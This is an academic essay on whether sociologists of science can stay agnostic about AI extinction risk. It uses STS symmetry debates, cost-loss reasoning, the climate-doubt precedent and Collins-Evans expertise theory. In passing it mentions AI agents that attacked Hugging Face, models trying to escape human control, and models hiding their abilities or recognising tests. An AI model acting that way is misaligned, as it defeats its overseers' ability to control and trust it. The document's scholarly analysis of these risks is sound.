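Which side a symmetrical study helps in an AI company depends largely on what the company's leaders believe. At Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement, an employee who considers an AI takeover fanciful probably has less authority on the subject than the safety researchers. A symmetrical study there should therefore help the sceptical employee and make the safety researchers wary. In a company whose leaders dismiss the danger, it should help worried employees.

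Martin's distinction between authority and power also applies within an AI company, where managers may defer to the safety team's expertise and still want to release a model on schedule. If a sociologist explained both the team's warnings and the managers' confidence by training, friendships and incentives, the managers could quote only the part about the warnings. The company could also limit what she published. CSIRO's condition that Scott clear her writing with it resembles Anthropic's veto over METR's review.

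Among AI ethics researchers, people who fear extinction have less authority. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes critics' responses to two 2023 documents, the extinction statement and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Some critics accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". A symmetrical study should help the signatories in this setting, because it would examine their reasons as well as their interests. Ethics researchers might complain that the study made a self-serving campaign look respectable.

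The difference in authority may be smaller elsewhere in universities. *Measuring the Machine* also cites a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, in which 36 per cent thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. That minority is too large for colleagues to treat as a fringe.

Legislators may take a warning seriously but reject the proposed remedy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six US Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses included Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who have all warned of catastrophe. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he did not expect anyone to pause its development, although Bengio and Russell had signed a letter calling for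 a pause.

In those hearings, then, people who warned of catastrophe had considerable authority, but the proposal for a pause had little. A symmetrical study of whether the danger was real would probably have helped those who doubted it, and a symmetrical study of whether to pause would probably have helped those who wanted a pause. Leach didn't attempt either. She calls the beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared "(mis)understandings" and treats the present harms of AI as established, so the reception of her paper can't show what effect a symmetrical study would have.

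The press is the setting where it is hardest to predict which side a symmetrical study would help, because neither side clearly has less authority there. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news presents AI in more cautionary terms than news elsewhere, but links much of this difference to North American news being more negative in general. Caution about AI also need not mean fear of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that critics of the focus on existential risk have sometimes received extensive media coverage, though few scholars had developed the critics' position rigorously.

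Journalists may also report such a study as a verdict. After a leading Australian newspaper reported Richards's first paper on vitamin C in 1983, she received many letters from people who thought she supported the treatment, some of whom asked for advice about their medication. Similarly, a reporter could use the same symmetrical study of AI risk to write either that a sociologist had shown fear of AI to be a product of its culture or that she took the fear seriously when others laughed at it.

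Researchers could test the predictions fairly cheaply. They could send the same draft to equal numbers of people on each side in several settings, then record who replied, who demanded changes and who passed it on. They would first have to ask people in each setting whose judgement on AI risk they trusted, because otherwise the researchers could decide after seeing the replies that whichever side welcomed the draft must have had less authority. An experiment could also measure whether readers trusted either side more after reading a symmetrical account.

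Authority can change during a study too. A sociologist who began work in 2022 would have found few politicians discussing extinction by AI. By the summer of 2023, prominent people had backed the warning by signing the extinction statement. If she had written a symmetrical study for politicians, the same text might have helped the worried side when she drafted it but the doubters by the time she published it.

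## Whether withholding judgement is evasion

A sociologist could write a study that both sides of the AI dispute accept as fair and still not tell them whether AI is dangerous. This can look like evasion to someone who expects an AI takeover within years.

### Who has made the charge

People who worry about AI have often accused their critics of changing the subject, but many of those critics had already decided that the danger was small. One was the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, who compared the fear of superintelligent machines with earlier beliefs that the world was about to be transformed. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) divides his case into 11 arguments about AI and 11 about the people who fear it, including the argument that they are joining something like a religion. MIRI replied to the second set of arguments that the psychology of belief reveals little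 about the outside world. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. MIRI also distrusted arguments that work equally well against true and false claims, since a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5.

MIRI accepted that an idea's strangeness is some evidence against it, but thought this should count for little once people have heard the arguments. That is good advice for anyone who can follow the arguments and see the evidence. It helps less when AI companies keep much of the evidence private and outsiders have to consider who is vouching for it.

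The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also denied the risk. In Haggstrom's (2018) summary of his essay, Chiang argues that superintelligent AI and capitalism both pursue goals that don't quite match human well-being, but that only capitalism is a real danger because only capitalism exists. Haggstrom rightly calls this a non sequitur, since something that doesn't exist yet can still become dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang's essay in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He thought the comparison with capitalism was a good point but didn't recommend the essay.

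The economist Tyler Cowen came closer to agnosticism. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he argued that most Americans had never lived through radical technological change and were about to. He said nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (The Free Press), he wrote that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" to people who predict a high existential risk. But he also advised people to "take the plunge" and go ahead with AI.

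Alexander answered him in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would be no reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't show that the chance of an attack was 1 per cent, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely.

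Past experience doesn't settle the matter either, because people can choose which experience to count. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but Alexander points out that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* wrote that if people were radically uncertain about AI, "the optimists would be more pessimistic, and the pessimists would be more optimistic".

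None of these writers was discussing STS or the symmetry principle, so applying their arguments to a sociologist who gives no verdict and recommends no policy is a reconstruction. They might tell her that refusing to decide is itself a decision, that agnosticism is too easy, or that it helps people who profit from doubt.

### Refusing to decide as a decision

Suppose a government is considering compulsory safety tests for AI systems. The tests would cost C and prevent a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Without the tests, the expected loss is p × L. The cost-loss rule is to act when this is greater than the cost:

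p × L > C, which means p > C / L

If C is 1 and L is 100, the government should require the tests when the chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss without tests | Cost of tests | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | No tests |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | Tests |

Now suppose the minister responsible can't tell whether the chance is 0.1 or 10 per cent. If he does nothing until he knows, the result is the same as if he had decided it was below 1 per cent, so in this sense he can't avoid deciding.

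He doesn't need an exact figure, though. If he gives the higher figure one chance in ten of being right and the lower one nine in ten, his overall probability is 1.09 per cent, which just justifies the tests. If he gives the higher figure only one chance in twenty, his overall probability is about 0.6 per cent and he should not require them. So he has to judge how credible the higher figure is, and that depends on what AI systems can do and what would stop them. He could learn from a symmetrical study why some experts say 0.1 per cent and others 10, and whether several of them took their figure from the same person, but not which figure was closer to the truth.

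The same example supports one of Alexander's complaints about Cowen, who had called existential risk "a distant possibility". Alexander asked whether that meant 33 per cent, 5 to 10 per cent or 1 per cent. If the tests cost 3 instead of 1, the threshold would be 3 per cent, and the minister would need to know which figure Cowen meant.

Alexander advises assigning a probability of 50 per cent in cases of total uncertainty, but this has the same problem he found with the list of alien motives. The outcomes can be listed as two possibilities, "extinction" and "no extinction", or as three, "extinction", "a lesser disaster" and "no disaster", and someone who knows nothing has no reason to prefer one list to the other. The minister can't get a probability from ignorance, so he has to look at evidence or ask someone who has.

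The sociologist's best reply is that the cost-loss rule applies to the minister, not to her. A historian who explains why a hospital came to favour an operation hasn't decided that any patient should go without it. If the minister asks the sociologist whether to require tests, she can say that her study doesn't answer the question and send him to people who assess the risk. She would be evading the question if she told him that nobody could answer it or that it wasn't worth asking.

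Another reply, suggested by Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) in *No funeral bells*, is that governments often act before the facts are settled, so agnosticism about the facts needn't lead to inaction. European regulators use the precautionary principle, which the European Commission described in 2000 as grounds for acting when scientists can't yet settle a question. Jasanoff had earlier used the term "serviceable truth" for knowledge that is scientifically acceptable and good enough to support a decision, so that people exposed to a risk don't have to wait for an impossible certainty.

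The cost-loss rule partly supports this view. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.01 per cent. Both of the minister's figures are above that, so he could require the tests without finding out which was right. The size of the loss depends partly on values, such as how much weight to give people who haven't been born. This fits Jasanoff and Simmet's claim that the facts governments use are always tied up with values.

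But somebody still has to judge which dangers are plausible enough to deserve precautions, or governments would have to prepare for every disaster that anyone could describe. Somebody also has to judge whether the precautions would work. If safety tests prevented only a tenth of catastrophes, the threshold would rise from 1 to 10 per cent.

A sociologist can't always say that assessing AI risk is someone else's job. The chance that safeguards will fail depends partly on how people in AI companies behave, for example whether engineers read a monitoring system's warnings or check that a test environment is cut off from the internet. Someone trained to observe organisations may be better at judging this than a computer scientist. If she saw engineers routinely ignoring warnings, she could leave the likely consequences out of her explanation of their beliefs, but she would have little excuse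 for not reporting those consequences elsewhere.

### Whether agnosticism is too easy

Forecasters who publish a number can turn out to be badly wrong. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated a 33 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and complained that Cowen had not done the "epistemic work" of producing an estimate. A sociologist who never gives one can't be wrong about AI risk, and she may also hope to stay on good terms with everyone.

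Woolgar admires the "strident agnosticism" of Dorothy Pawluch, his co-author on the ontological gerrymandering paper. By this he means refusing to accept any established definition of a problem and continuing to ask what other definitions are possible. He denies that it is a way to avoid political commitment, and says that it "requires courage". He also calls it an aspiration rather than a method with a guaranteed result, and compares it with good fieldwork, which depends on researchers reporting their own failures candidly.

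The sociologists who studied live controversies in the 1980s would probably agree that withholding judgement takes courage. CSIRO repeatedly challenged Scott's conclusions, and Moertel called half of Richards's paper a diatribe. But withholding judgement can take courage and still be evasion. A politician who bravely refuses to answer a question through an hour of hostile interviewing still hasn't answered it. Alexander wanted Cowen to commit himself to a claim about AI, and a person can accept being unpopular without doing that.

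How unpopular it is to withhold judgement also depends on the audience. In a sociology department where everyone thinks an AI takeover is absurd, refusing to call it absurd might take courage, but refusing to endorse it would take none.

Woolgar's account of neutrality is unclear. He insists that agnosticism is "emphatically not" a matter of staying neutral on the sidelines, then says that doing so is "productively provocative". He describes something closer to resisting whichever view is dominant. Someone with this habit would usefully question both the alarm at an AI safety organisation and the confidence at a company that dismissed the danger. But a view may be dominant because the evidence for it is very good. If repeated tests showed that a model was trying to escape human control, an analyst who resisted that conclusion on principle would be ignoring the tests.

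He also considers the complaint that studies like his neglect real problems, such as environmental crises. He replies that conventional sociology has failed abjectly to solve these problems, and that people need to understand how uncertainty about the nature of a problem contributes to it. The first part of this reply is weak, because the failure of one approach is no evidence that another will succeed. The second part may well apply to AI. People who see the problem as rogue machines will look for different solutions from people who see it as reckless companies, though understanding this won't help them work out how long they have to find one.

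A better answer for the sociologist is that she does risk being wrong about why a warning spread. Suppose she claims that a warning about AI spread through a parliament because one foundation paid for the briefings. A rival might find letters showing that the politicians were alarmed before the foundation existed. Her agnosticism about AI would be too easy only if her explanations were also too vague to refute.

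The researcher could go further and publish her own estimate of the risk separately. Lynch (2017) notes in *STS, symmetry and post-truth* that symmetry restricts only her explanation. Publishing an estimate would make her as answerable as any other forecaster. People who disagreed with it might refuse to talk to her, but she could avoid this by leaving the estimate with a colleague and publishing it after the interviews.

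### The climate precedent

The most damaging charge against agnosticism is that it helps people who benefit from doubt, and Bruno Latour raised it against himself. *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour 2004) quotes a newspaper editorial about the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who thought the scientific debate about global warming was closing against his party and advised it to make "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue".

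Latour had spent much of his career showing the lack of certainty behind scientific facts, hoping to free the public from facts that people had accepted too early. He now asked whether he had been "foolishly mistaken", and why he found it so hard to say plainly that global warming is a fact. He also recognised his field's habits in conspiracy theorists, whose weapons, he wrote, still carried the trademark "Made in Criticalland". Both begin by disbelieving what people say and then explain events by powerful forces working in secret. Academics blame society or capitalism where conspiracy theorists blame a few greedy people, but he found the explanations troublingly similar.

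Latour did not renounce his earlier work. He compared himself to an officer checking old equipment against a new threat, and said the aim had always been to get closer to facts, not away from them. He thought bare facts gave only a partial picture of what he called "matters of concern". He wanted scholars to turn to these, and to protect things instead of debunking them.

Holman (2020), in *STS, Post-truth, and the Rediscovery of Bullshit*, finds from Luntz's full memo that he thought Republicans had the better arguments and Democrats were winning by appealing to resentment and fear. In Luntz's view, environmental regulation had known costs, and the science in 2002 was too uncertain to justify them. People usually read the memo as telling Republicans to hide the truth, but Holman finds that it didn't.

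Luntz may still have spread ignorance, as Holman acknowledges. But to show that he did, one has to judge whether the evidence on climate change was already good enough to act on. An analyst who has set that question aside can report only that one side called the doubt manufactured and the other called it honest. This is a drawback of symmetry, since whether doubt is honest or manufactured is often what the public most needs to know.

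Luntz's advice also depended on people mistakenly thinking that a government must be certain before it acts. Under the cost-loss rule, with a threshold of 1 per cent, an industry that opposed regulation would have to show that disaster was very unlikely, not just that scientists weren't certain.

### The post-truth exchange

Sociologists of science returned to the subject after the American election of 2016. Oxford Dictionaries had chosen "post-truth" as its word of the year, for circumstances in which emotion and personal belief influence public opinion more than objective facts do. The sociologist Steve Fuller urged STS to claim the post-truth era as its own achievement, arguing that it resulted from everyone adopting symmetry. Sismondo (2017) disagreed in *Post-truth?*, an editorial in *Social Studies of Science*. He argued that the field's case studies show how much equipment, effort,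 skill and checking people need to establish a fact. He added that when STS scholars say a fact could have been otherwise, they rarely mean that "it could easily be otherwise".

In *STS as science or politics?*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017) accused Sismondo of rewriting the field's history. They said that, whatever the field's founders intended, the logic of symmetry invites scepticism about experts because it made scientific work hard to distinguish from political work. They added that effort doesn't separate knowledge from lies, since Joseph Goebbels put a great deal of work into propaganda. They also pointed out that sociologists are horrified when tobacco companies pay scientists to keep a dispute going, a reaction that would make no sense if science were just another form of politics.

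This position is compatible with Collins's rule about the natural world, which he had meant for explaining disputes, not for advising governments. He and his colleagues wrote that policymakers can't wait for the truth to settle, and that sociologists can help them by reporting how far scientists agree. Sociologists are "experts on the nature of consensus, not the substantive findings of science". Collins and Evans had also been working since 2002 on how to decide who counts as an expert.

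Lynch thought that both Fuller and Collins had stretched symmetry far beyond Bloor's original rule. In Bloor's version, an explanation of a controversy neither continues the controversy nor resolves it. It can say that scientists could have reached another conclusion without saying that they should have. Lynch called it "the height of hubris" to think that STS had supplied the methods for manufacturing controversies, and asked whether anyone could trace a causal chain from STS to climate sceptics. Collins and colleagues had claimed only a "clear resonance" between the field's views and post-truth politics, whether or not one had influenced the other.

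Lynch seems right about what symmetry implies, and the lack of a causal chain from STS to climate denial is a good reason not to blame the field for it. But a symmetrical study can mislead people who don't know its rules, like the newspaper readers who thought Richards supported treatment with vitamin C.

Jasanoff and Simmet also reject the blame. Their history of American regulation suggests that the tactics of doubt came from companies, which from the late 1970s fought regulators by accusing government scientists of letting politics contaminate science. The companies appealed to an ideal of pure science that no regulator could meet, because regulators have to decide with imperfect knowledge. Sismondo describes a similar case in which Scott Pruitt, Donald Trump's choice to run the Environmental Protection Agency, officially held that there wasn't yet enough evidence that people were changing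 the climate.

If this is right, people who promote doubt rely less on the idea that facts are constructed than on exaggerating how certain facts have to be. A symmetrical study might then weaken their case, because it would show how much judgement and trust went into science that everyone now accepts, and therefore that good science never met the standard they demand.

Holman agrees that STS didn't cause post-truth politics. He traces it to conservative critics of the American media, who began arguing in the 1940s that supposedly objective journalism was biased. Their successors built their own radio and television outlets. This took decades of effort and ingenuity, so the hard work that Sismondo emphasises doesn't distinguish science from post-truth politics. Holman thinks STS needs grounds for excluding people who don't care whether what they say is true, and he proposes replacing symmetry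 with "equity". An analyst would still look for social and non-social causes behind every belief, true or false, but would finish by giving each belief "only the credibility it is due". He adds that an impartial judge begins a trial with an open mind but eventually gives a verdict.

Holman's example is flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it twice, then approved it in 2015 after a meeting at which women described their condition. Holman analysed the transcript, and a colleague who didn't know the background repeated the analysis. Both found that some women considered their problem biological, while others attributed it to their relationships or to what society expected of them. The manufacturer had brought all the women who considered their problem biological to the meeting, and about two-thirds of the women who spoke had ties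 to the company. Holman concludes that the FDA should not have let the company fill the meeting with friendly witnesses.

This is persuasive as a judgement of the meeting, but it doesn't establish whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. Someone had to examine the trials to find that out, as the FDA's own reviewers did before recommending against approval. A sociologist could likewise show that AI companies had packed a parliamentary hearing, and condemn the hearing, without knowing how dangerous AI is. Equity would let her say more than symmetry does about who deserved to be heard. But unlike a judge, who has heard evidence on the question the court must decide, she would have collected most of her evidence on a different question.

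### Where the comparison with climate fails

Latour could regret helping to cast doubt on climate science because scientists had largely agreed that people were warming the planet. Weinel calls such a dispute a counterfeit scientific controversy, one that the public thinks is unsettled although specialists have settled it. Specialists have not settled the dispute about AI catastrophe. Bengio and Christiano think the danger is serious, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who are also computer scientists, expect people to keep control of AI. A sociologist who reports this disagreement is describing the situation accurately, and treating the sceptics as merchants of doubt would wrongly imply that the experts agree.

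It is also less clear who profits from doubt about AI. Oil companies had an obvious interest in uncertainty about global warming. An AI company might use uncertainty to argue against safety tests, but the heads of several leading companies signed the extinction statement, and some critics think the companies profit from alarm instead. The same agnostic study could help one company calm the public and another impress investors.

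AI companies can also prolong doubt by withholding their own evidence. They don't have to pay scientists to dispute a result that nobody outside the company has seen. Even if they have good reasons for secrecy, the uncertainty lasts just as long. A sociologist can document this without deciding how large the risk is.

The comparison with climate works better for smaller claims. People disagree about what the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face means for the future, but OpenAI itself accepts that its agents carried it out. If a sociologist wrote that safety researchers "believe" the agents broke in, she would be casting doubt on a settled matter, much as Latour feared he had done. She would have to keep checking which claims were still open, because one that was open when she began her study might be settled by the time she published it.

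### Telling discipline from a dodge

A sociologist who finds an AI takeover far-fetched can easily bracket predictions of extinction. A better test of her self-discipline is whether she also brackets claims she likes, such as the claim that fear of extinction distracts governments from more important harms. Readers can check this by taking a sentence she wrote about AI safety researchers and replacing them with a group she admires. If it then seems unfair to write about "what they view as" dangers, she has bracketed selectively. The same test works on a study of sceptics by someone who is worried about AI.

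She should also state the limits of her study where people will notice them. After thirty pages on who funds whom, many readers will think they have learned something about whether the fear is justified. A sentence in the abstract saying that the findings leave this open would help, particularly if journalists read only the abstract. It would also help if she said what would make her stop bracketing a claim, because if no evidence could change what she brackets, her agnosticism is no longer a response to uncertainty. For example, she might accept that a model had tried to escape human control once its developer and independent testers agreed that it had.

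Evasion is easiest to detect in policy advice. Cowen called for radical agnosticism and then advised people to go ahead with AI, which makes sense only if the risk is small enough to accept. Oldenburg and Papyshev's policy trials likewise depend on any harm being correctable. An agnostic who demanded a worldwide ban on advanced AI would also be relying on an estimate she claimed not to have. So would one who advised the minister to wait for better evidence, because in the example above waiting is the right choice only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent.

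An agnostic can still advise the minister. She could recommend that outside researchers see more of the companies' evidence, since people who put the risk at 0.1 per cent and people who put it at 10 per cent both need that evidence to find out who is right. She could also tell him that the tests are worth their cost only if the risk is above 1 per cent, so that he knows what to ask the people who study the AI systems.

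## How analysts of science have tried to judge expert claims

A minister who wants to know whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 1 per cent has to decide whom to ask. Some sociologists of science have tried to help with such choices. This was awkward for them because they had spent years showing how hard it is to say what makes scientists' knowledge special.

### Who should be heard

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans 2002) made the best-known proposal. It described two past waves of research in the field and called for a third. In the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists took the authority of science for granted and tried to explain its success. From the early 1970s, sociologists studied science as a social activity and gave good reasons for listening to people without scientific qualifications, but they never said where to stop. If scientists have no special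 access to the truth, it isn't obvious why a government should prefer their advice on vaccines to anyone else's. The third wave was meant to solve this "problem of extension" by treating expertise as something real that people gain through experience.

A person with contributory expertise knows enough to do the work of a field. Someone with interactional expertise can't do the work but can discuss it intelligently with specialists, and sociologists of science usually aim for this level. In 2006, Collins answered a set of technical questions about gravitational waves, and most of the specialists who compared his answers with a physicist's couldn't tell which were which.

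Collins and Evans applied these categories to Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. Radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident had contaminated the hills where the sheep grazed. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved there, but government scientists were reluctant to learn from them. Collins and Evans concluded only that these farmers had scientific expertise, because they were a small group of specialists without certificates. Many other readers drew the broader conclusion that ordinary people have such expertise.

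They also distinguished expertise from the right to a say. Suppose London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and employed the farmers as managers. The financiers would have had a right to be consulted because they owned the sheep, but the farmers would still have been the ones who understood the sheep. Similarly, everyone whom AI might harm has a right to a say in AI policy, but that doesn't make them experts on AI systems.

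The theory is about who should be heard on a technical question. It doesn't identify who is right, and experts with excellent credentials and long experience often disagree. The theory does exclude some people, including scientists who comment outside their speciality, whom Collins and Evans treat as ordinary citizens.

Some analysts of science thought the public should sometimes have less influence on technical judgements. In 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask for nuclear fuel, and television viewers saw the flask survive. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask. A company's public demonstration of a well-behaved AI system might mislead people in the same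 way, because most viewers wouldn't know which difficult conditions were missing.

### Who sets the question

Several STS scholars objected to the proposal in 2003. Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, argued that citizens add knowledge that experts lack, hold experts to account, and challenge how officials frame the question. Without that challenge, experts may give good answers to the wrong question. She doubted that an analyst could identify the relevant experts first and bring in politics afterwards, because a society's institutions help determine what counts as expertise.

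Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave*, objected to "propositionalism", the habit of treating public disputes as disagreements about whether certain statements are true. People may be arguing about what the issue is. A farmer who distrusts an official statement that the sheep are safe may also want to know why the officials were so confident the last time they were wrong. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised Collins and Evans for starting from the "core-set", the few scientists who work directly on a disputed question.

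These objections matter for AI. Suppose a parliamentary committee asks whether companies can keep a very capable AI system under control. Safety researchers are obvious people to consult, but a citizen might also ask why anyone should build such a system, or who would give the orders to one that obeyed perfectly. A panel chosen for its experience with AI models might never consider those questions.

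Collins and Evans had partly allowed for this. They accepted that specialists "may not have been given questions that correspond with public concerns", and they left decisions about acceptable risk to politics. In practice, technical and political judgements are harder to separate. When Anthropic rates a catastrophic risk as "low", for example, it combines a technical estimate with a judgement about how much risk counts as low. But the critics' point doesn't make expertise less necessary. Once people have agreed to ask whether a model is hiding its abilities, someone who has tested models for this is a better guide than someone who hasn't.

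### Experts on machines that don't exist

Nobody has experimented on an AI system that could take over the world, so nobody has contributory expertise on one, but people do have it on parts of the problem. Machine learning researchers know how training changes a model's behaviour, security specialists know how intruders avoid detection, and engineers who run power stations know what an attacker would need to control one. A minister who consulted only machine learning researchers would get less informed answers about what the models would have to overcome than about the models themselves.

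Collins and Evans called questions of this kind "reflexive historical science" and gave global warming as their example. It is historical because it happens only once and nobody can rerun it in a laboratory, and reflexive because people's decisions change the outcome. Collins and Evans did not expect experts to settle such questions in the foreseeable future, and they wanted specialists in politics and regulation to contribute as experts.

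AI catastrophe fits this description well. A computer scientist who predicts a takeover is also predicting what governments and companies will do, a subject on which computer scientists have no special authority. Christiano avoided part of this difficulty by making his "coin flip" conditional on development continuing as fast as possible. Someone else can then estimate how likely that pace is.

Skill in machine learning does not necessarily carry over to forecasting. Collins and Evans use the term "referred expertise" for experience in one field that helps a person judge work in another. The manager of a large physics project may never have built its detectors, but her work on other experiments helps her understand the problems their builders face. Similarly, a machine learning researcher should be better than most people at spotting what a forecast of AI progress has left out. But Collins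 and Evans warn that scientists' opinions about distant fields usually rest on simplified accounts of those fields.

Knowing a subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it. In a long study of political predictions, published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that specialists did about as well outside their own fields as inside them. Politics may be harder to predict than next year's AI models. Still, Hinton understood neural networks as well as anyone, and his prediction about radiologists, which also depended on hospitals, failed. One failure is weak evidence about a whole profession, but it gives the minister a reason to ask how an expert's earlier forecasts turned out, as well as what the expert has built.

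### What a sociologist could fairly judge

An STS scholar who had spent a year or two among AI researchers might have enough interactional expertise to be useful to the minister. She could tell him when two witnesses who disagreed about whether people could "control" an AI system meant different things by the word. She could find out which witnesses had tested models and which had only read about the tests. She might also translate between safety and ethics researchers, which according to Collins and Evans requires interactional expertise in both fields.

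Collins and Evans list other things that people can judge with little technical knowledge, an ability they call discrimination. People can ask whether a claim is consistent with the speaker's other claims, whether the speaker has been unreliable before, and whether the claim is worryingly self-serving. A sociologist could have used these questions to compare Anthropic's letter to Congress about its hacking incidents with what its researchers wrote about them, but she could not have judged from the comparison how dangerous the models were.

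She would also lack the expertise to answer if the minister asked whether a model had behaved well because of its training or because it had recognised a test. Researchers who work on this disagree, and she could follow their argument without being able to settle it.

In *Behind the Screens*, William T. Lynch (2021) describes a cynical view of such work: that STS scholars gain influence by "changing the subject" from the science itself to what they say about it. The charge would be fair if the sociologist answered a question about AI systems with a theory about AI researchers, but less fair if she told the minister which parts of the question she couldn't answer and who could answer them.

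### A sociologist's argument about AI

Collins has also used what he learned about scientists to argue about AI itself. The physicists in his laser study couldn't build a working laser from written instructions alone, because the work required tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up from one another and can't fully put into words.

If people acquire much of their ability by living and working with others, a machine that can't do so should lack that ability. Collins drew on such findings to argue that computers could copy some kinds of human action but would have to become social to copy the rest. In his article on symmetry, he wrote that artificial intelligence "still awaits the breakthrough" that would make this possible.

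Collins made this argument in 2014, and it has held up only in part. Language models have since learned a great deal about social life from text, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves on a message board. One could defend Collins by saying that training on an enormous amount of human writing was the breakthrough he was waiting for. But his evidence was about how physicists learn, so it couldn't establish what a machine that learns differently would need.

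The same research may be a better guide to biological weapons, where the question is partly about people. If physicists with written instructions couldn't build a laser without help, a novice with written instructions might not be able to grow a dangerous virus. This supports Ahmed's point that having instructions is different from being able to make a weapon. But a chatbot can answer questions and suggest why an experiment failed, so it may replace some of the help a colleague would give. Assessors could test this by giving novices a harmless laboratory procedure, letting half of them use an AI model, and counting how many in each group succeeded. The laser research suggests this experiment is worth doing, but it can't be used to predict the result.

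### When an analyst may take sides

In the same article, Collins asks when an analyst would be forced to give up symmetry, a situation he calls forced asymmetry. As in his example of the Mass, one side would have to perceive the truth more or less directly. If one group said grass was green and another said it was red, an analyst might reasonably explain only the second belief by upbringing.

He thinks this almost never happens in science, because even the best scientists have witnessed proof only in their own small specialities. For the rest, they trust colleagues, instruments and earlier experiments. An airline passenger can tell that the aeroplane is flying, but this gives her no direct knowledge of the theory of aerodynamics. Similarly, someone who watches an AI model write a working program can see that the program works, but not what goals the model has, if any, or how a more capable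 one would behave.

Collins makes an exception for social life. He had never used public transport in Louisiana, but he was sure that he couldn't buy a second bus ticket in Baton Rouge to keep the seat next to him empty. He told a physicist friend that they could both be more certain of this than the friend would be of the first detection of a gravitational wave. If he is right, a sociologist who has worked inside an AI company can say with some confidence that its engineers treat warnings from the monitoring system as a nuisance, but she has much less right to say that the models are dangerous.

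Collins also wants policymakers to break symmetry deliberately, since governments have to act before scientists agree. His example is Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who declined to distribute drugs that reduce the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies. Mbeki correctly pointed out that some scientists considered the drugs poisonous. In a 2009 essay for *Nature*, reposted by the website AIDSTruth, Collins wrote that Mbeki was right in logic but "wrong for all practical purposes". A historian following the symmetry principle would explain both groups of scientists' beliefs in the same way, but a president deciding whether to distribute the drugs should have listened to the better-supported group.

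For policy, Collins recommends relying on the judgement of "the wisest people", who may still turn out to be wrong. He admits this raises a lot of questions. His advice would have been enough for Mbeki, because nearly all the relevant specialists agreed, but it doesn't help a minister choose between Christiano and Narayanan.

Collins calls his wider position elective modernism, the view that the values of science are good in themselves and that a society can choose them without first proving that they work. He takes these values from Merton, who thought scientists should share their findings, judge claims by the evidence rather than by who makes them, put truth before personal gain, and subject every claim to organised doubt.

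Collins doesn't defend these values by their results because most scientists turn out to be wrong, and it can take decades to find out which ones. Anyone who valued only science with correct results would value a small part of it, and wouldn't yet know which part. So he admires even economic forecasters who are wrong year after year, as long as they are honestly looking for the truth. He and Evans had defended the authority of specialists in a similar way in 2002, saying that this was "the kind of society we like".

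An elective modernist could therefore respect both Christiano and Narayanan for arguing in public, even without knowing which of them is right about AI. He could also criticise a company for hiding its evidence, whether it was spreading alarm or reassurance.

This seems a good reason to want honest research on AI risk, but a weaker reason to act on what the researchers say. Honest inquiry might still be admirable if it predicted what AI systems will do no better than guesswork, but the minister would have no use for it. To justify taking scientists' advice, Collins needs some link between scientific values and getting things right, which is the kind of support he says the values don't need.

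Puddephatt would let analysts say more about the world than Collins does. He draws on the American pragmatist George Herbert Mead, who saw no sharp line between knowing about minds and knowing about things. A sociologist infers what campaigners believe from recordings and documents, and can be wrong because people sometimes misspeak or are misunderstood. Facts about beliefs are therefore no safer in principle than facts about crime rates, and sociologists who are willing to assert what people believe can't reject facts about crime rates just because someone has to infer them.

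Puddephatt thinks that analysts should be agnostic only about points that are still in dispute. He cites Jerry Williams's study of earthquakes in Texas. Everyone agreed that companies were doing more fracking, which releases oil and gas by breaking up underground rock, and that there had been more earthquakes. They disagreed about whether the fracking had caused the earthquakes, so Williams had to withhold judgement only on that. An analyst of AI risk could likewise state as fact that AI agents can complete longer tasks than they could two years ago, but remain agnostic about whether this will lead to a loss of control.

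Pragmatists also expect to correct their claims when their predictions fail. This approach is sensible for claims that researchers can test soon, but it doesn't help with a prediction of extinction.

### Good enough for a decision

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advise American regulators, Jasanoff introduced the idea of serviceable truth, which starts from the need to make a decision. Serviceable truth must be acceptable to scientists and good enough for a decision, and it must also assure people exposed to a risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests while waiting for certainty.

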